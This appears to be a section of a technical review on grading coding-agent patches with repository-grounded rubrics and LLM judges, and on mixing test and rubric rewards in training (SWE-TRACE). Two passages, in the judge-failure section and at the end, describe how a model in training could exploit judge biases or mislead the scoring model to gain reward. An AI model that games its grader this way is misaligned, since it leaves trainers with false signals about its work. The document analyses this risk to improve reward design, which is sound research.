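Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, built such a grader at the software company Faros AI. It works in two stages:

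1. An agent explores the project as it stood before the change, without its version history, and writes yes/no criteria for the issue. Each has a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria cover where the patch makes changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it damages anything else and how the changed code should behave.
2. A second model receives the issue, a patch and the criteria, but not their weights. It marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

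The agent is given only the number of lines the human patch changed, and this number sets the approximate number of criteria. The median cost of a rubric was about 25 cents, and each judgment cost about half a cent.

In one issue from Django, a web framework, a date field crashed if someone entered an enormous year. Thirteen of fifteen automated systems fixed this by extending an existing error handler, which returns the invalid date as text. The human developers returned the string "0-0-0" instead, and the project's tests require that string, although the issue never mentions it. All fifteen systems therefore failed. The rubric has nine criteria with a total weight of 22. Nine of the thirteen patches scored 1.0, and the other four, which also edited other files, scored 0.91. The human patch missed criteria with a combined weight of 5, so it scored 17/22, or 0.77. In this case the rubric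 gave high scores to a reasonable fix that both the tests and a comparison with the human patch would have penalized.

Gerek and colleagues graded 7,291 patches from fifteen systems on SWE-bench Verified to see how well the scores agree with tests in general. For 400 issues, some patches passed the tests and others failed. When a passing patch was paired with a failing one for the same issue, the passing patch got the higher rubric score 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50%. The rate was 83.8% on issues not used to tune the instructions for writing rubrics.

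This is useful information for a grader that doesn't run the code, but its errors are frequent enough to matter in training. It scored 17.9% of failing patches at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches no higher than the average failing patch.

### Whether rubrics favour the reference

A rubric could still reward resemblance to the reference indirectly. The model that wrote the rubrics finished training after the benchmark's issues and fixes became public, so it might have memorized the human patches and turned their details into criteria. Gerek and colleagues tested for this by dividing the passing patches into those that resembled the human patch and those that didn't.

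They compared only the added lines of source code. After replacing most names, numbers and text strings with placeholders, they counted how many of the human patch's three-token sequences also appeared in the other patch. They classified a patch as written differently if it contained fewer than half of these sequences, which was true of 38% of the passing patches.

| Patches | Average rubric score | Chance of outscoring a failing patch |
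|---|---|---|
| Passing, written like the human patch | 0.872 | 87.2% |
| Passing, written differently | 0.777 | 76.3% |
| Failing | 0.512 | – |

The rubric therefore favours patches that resemble the reference by about 0.1. But it usually ranks a working patch above a failing one even when the working patch looks different from the reference, so it does much more than measure similarity. The result also held for a stricter measure that counted exactly matching lines (88.4% against 80.0%), and for the 198 issues that had both kinds of passing patch (88.5% against 75.9%).

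The score gap was widest for criteria about where to make the change, at 0.793 against 0.680. Gerek and colleagues think this suggests that some criteria describe the human developers' approach rather than a real requirement. They can't tell whether the model remembered that approach or worked it out from the project. Some of the gap may also be deserved, because tests let some wrong patches through, and a patch that departs from the human fix may be more likely to be one of them.

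The same analysis measured what share of the human patch's added lines each of the fifteen systems reproduced exactly in its passing patches. The average was 0.78 for a small model fine-tuned on similar tasks, 0.51 for a system built on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 0.26 and 0.38 for the other thirteen, including SWE-RL. Although SWE-RL was trained to produce patches resembling human ones, its passing patches on new issues were not unusually close to them. This fits the argument that a model can't copy a reference it has to guess, but it is weak evidence about the reward itself because the systems used different models and solved different issues.

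If a rubric served as the training reward, a premium of 0.1 would matter most once the model could solve a task. In groups where every patch works, the premium would narrow the model's solutions as a similarity reward does, though less consistently.

### How judges go wrong

A judge can miss an error that any parser would find. One patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, made the requested changes but left a stray fragment of code in another function. The file could not load, yet the patch scored 0.943 because the rubric had no criterion for valid code and the judge marked the requested changes as present. A syntax check, like the one VeriReason uses to give unparseable designs a score of zero, would have caught the error without an environment to run the project.

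Judges can also give different scores to identical code. Another Django issue asked for a change to a single setting. Four systems submitted patches that made only this change. Three of the patches scored 0.76 and the other scored 0.24. A patch that made the same change and added a paragraph of documentation scored 0.143. In a GRPO group, score gaps like these would look like large differences in quality.

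These cases are more extreme than usual. When the judge graded the same patch five times against the same rubric, the scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.02. When the agent wrote a new rubric, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. A trainer should therefore use one rubric for all the attempts in a group, so that differences between rubrics don't affect the comparison. However, a bad criterion in that rubric will push every attempt in the same wrong direction.

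Gerek and colleagues cite earlier studies that found other weaknesses in judges. Some prefer longer answers, some change their choice when the two candidates swap places, and some reverse a correct verdict after a rewrite that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A model in training could exploit each of these, and might learn, for instance, to add comments stating that the patch meets a likely requirement. This is a prediction, since the fifteen systems had not trained against this rubric, and the measured error rates describe patches written with no incentive to exploit it.

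The rubric may also become less informative as models improve. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. This may be partly because a strong system's failures are nearly right, or are correct patches that a faulty test rejects, as in the case of the enormous year. A reward based on this score would barely distinguish a strong model's passes from its failures.

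### What tests miss

Judges can also catch problems that tests don't cover. The fix for a third Django issue had to stop a model's default sort order from affecting how database queries group their results. One system's patch did this, but it also stopped explicitly requested sort orders from affecting grouping. It passed the tests, which covered only the default order. The rubric required explicit sorting to keep its effect on grouping, and the judge correctly marked that criterion as unmet.

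The patch's total score of 0.083, against 0.958 for the human patch, exaggerates the finding. The criterion about explicit sorting had a weight of 3 out of 24, so failing it alone would have lowered the score by 0.125. Most of the remaining loss came from criteria that required the human developers' method, or from the judge marking behaviour as missing when the patch had kept it. The individual verdicts were more useful here than the total score.

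Working code may still be unsuitable for a project. Maintainers who reviewed patches for METR would not have merged many that passed the tests. Rubrics can include some of the things a reviewer would look for, such as unrelated edits, unnecessary dependencies or weakened tests. In one study, such criteria alone ranked passing patches above failing ones only 58.3% of the time, compared with 76% to 77% for each of the other three kinds of criteria. A low figure is natural for qualities unrelated to passing tests, since a patch can be tidy and still not fix the bug. But the study compared the scores only with test results, so it doesn't show that the criteria predict what maintainers would accept. Showing that would require maintainers to grade the same patches.

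### Training with tests and a rubric together

When tests are incomplete, a trainer can let them decide the main ranking and use a rubric for the rest. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents this way in *SWE-TRACE*. They argue that test results alone reward an efficient solution and a rambling one equally, give no guidance when every attempt fails, and pass on any errors in the tests.

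Their rubric grades the whole attempt rather than just the patch. Its criteria cover whether the agent worked on the relevant files, made the right kind of edit, avoided repeating useless checks and stayed within a reasonable number of steps. A trained scoring model turns these into a score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is

- (1 − γ) × s if the patch fails the tests;
- γ + (1 − γ) × s if it passes.

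Here γ is a constant between ½ and 1, unrelated to the discount factor above. With γ = 0.7, failing attempts score between 0 and 0.3 and passing ones between 0.7 and 1, so the worst pass scores 0.4 more than the best failure. An agent that fixes the bug in an unexpected file may lose rubric points, but it still scores higher than any agent that fails.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with a pure test reward, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model solved.

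| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The rubric added 2.7 points for the small model and 2.4 for the large one. The large model's gain is about 12 of 500 issues, which is less than the standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two independent results. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models improved by a similar amount, but the evidence for higher accuracy is still modest. With tests alone, the small model ended slightly below its starting point, perhaps because it more often failed every attempt in a group and had less to learn from.

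Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue with the rubric. The reward directly encouraged this, since the criteria included the number of steps and repeated checks. A reward based only on tests would not have encouraged brevity.

The comparison doesn't show which criteria helped. A rubric that only limited steps, or one that only named the right files, might have achieved part of the gain. The second possibility would fit the results for SWE-RL and *Nemotron-Cascade*, where much of the benefit of rewarding similarity may have come from teaching the model where to make a change.

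The gap between passes and failures also matters only in groups that contain both. If all attempts in a group pass, or all fail, the constant γ cancels out of the GRPO advantages and the rubric alone determines the update. An agent that learns to mislead the scoring model then gains as much as it would without tests.
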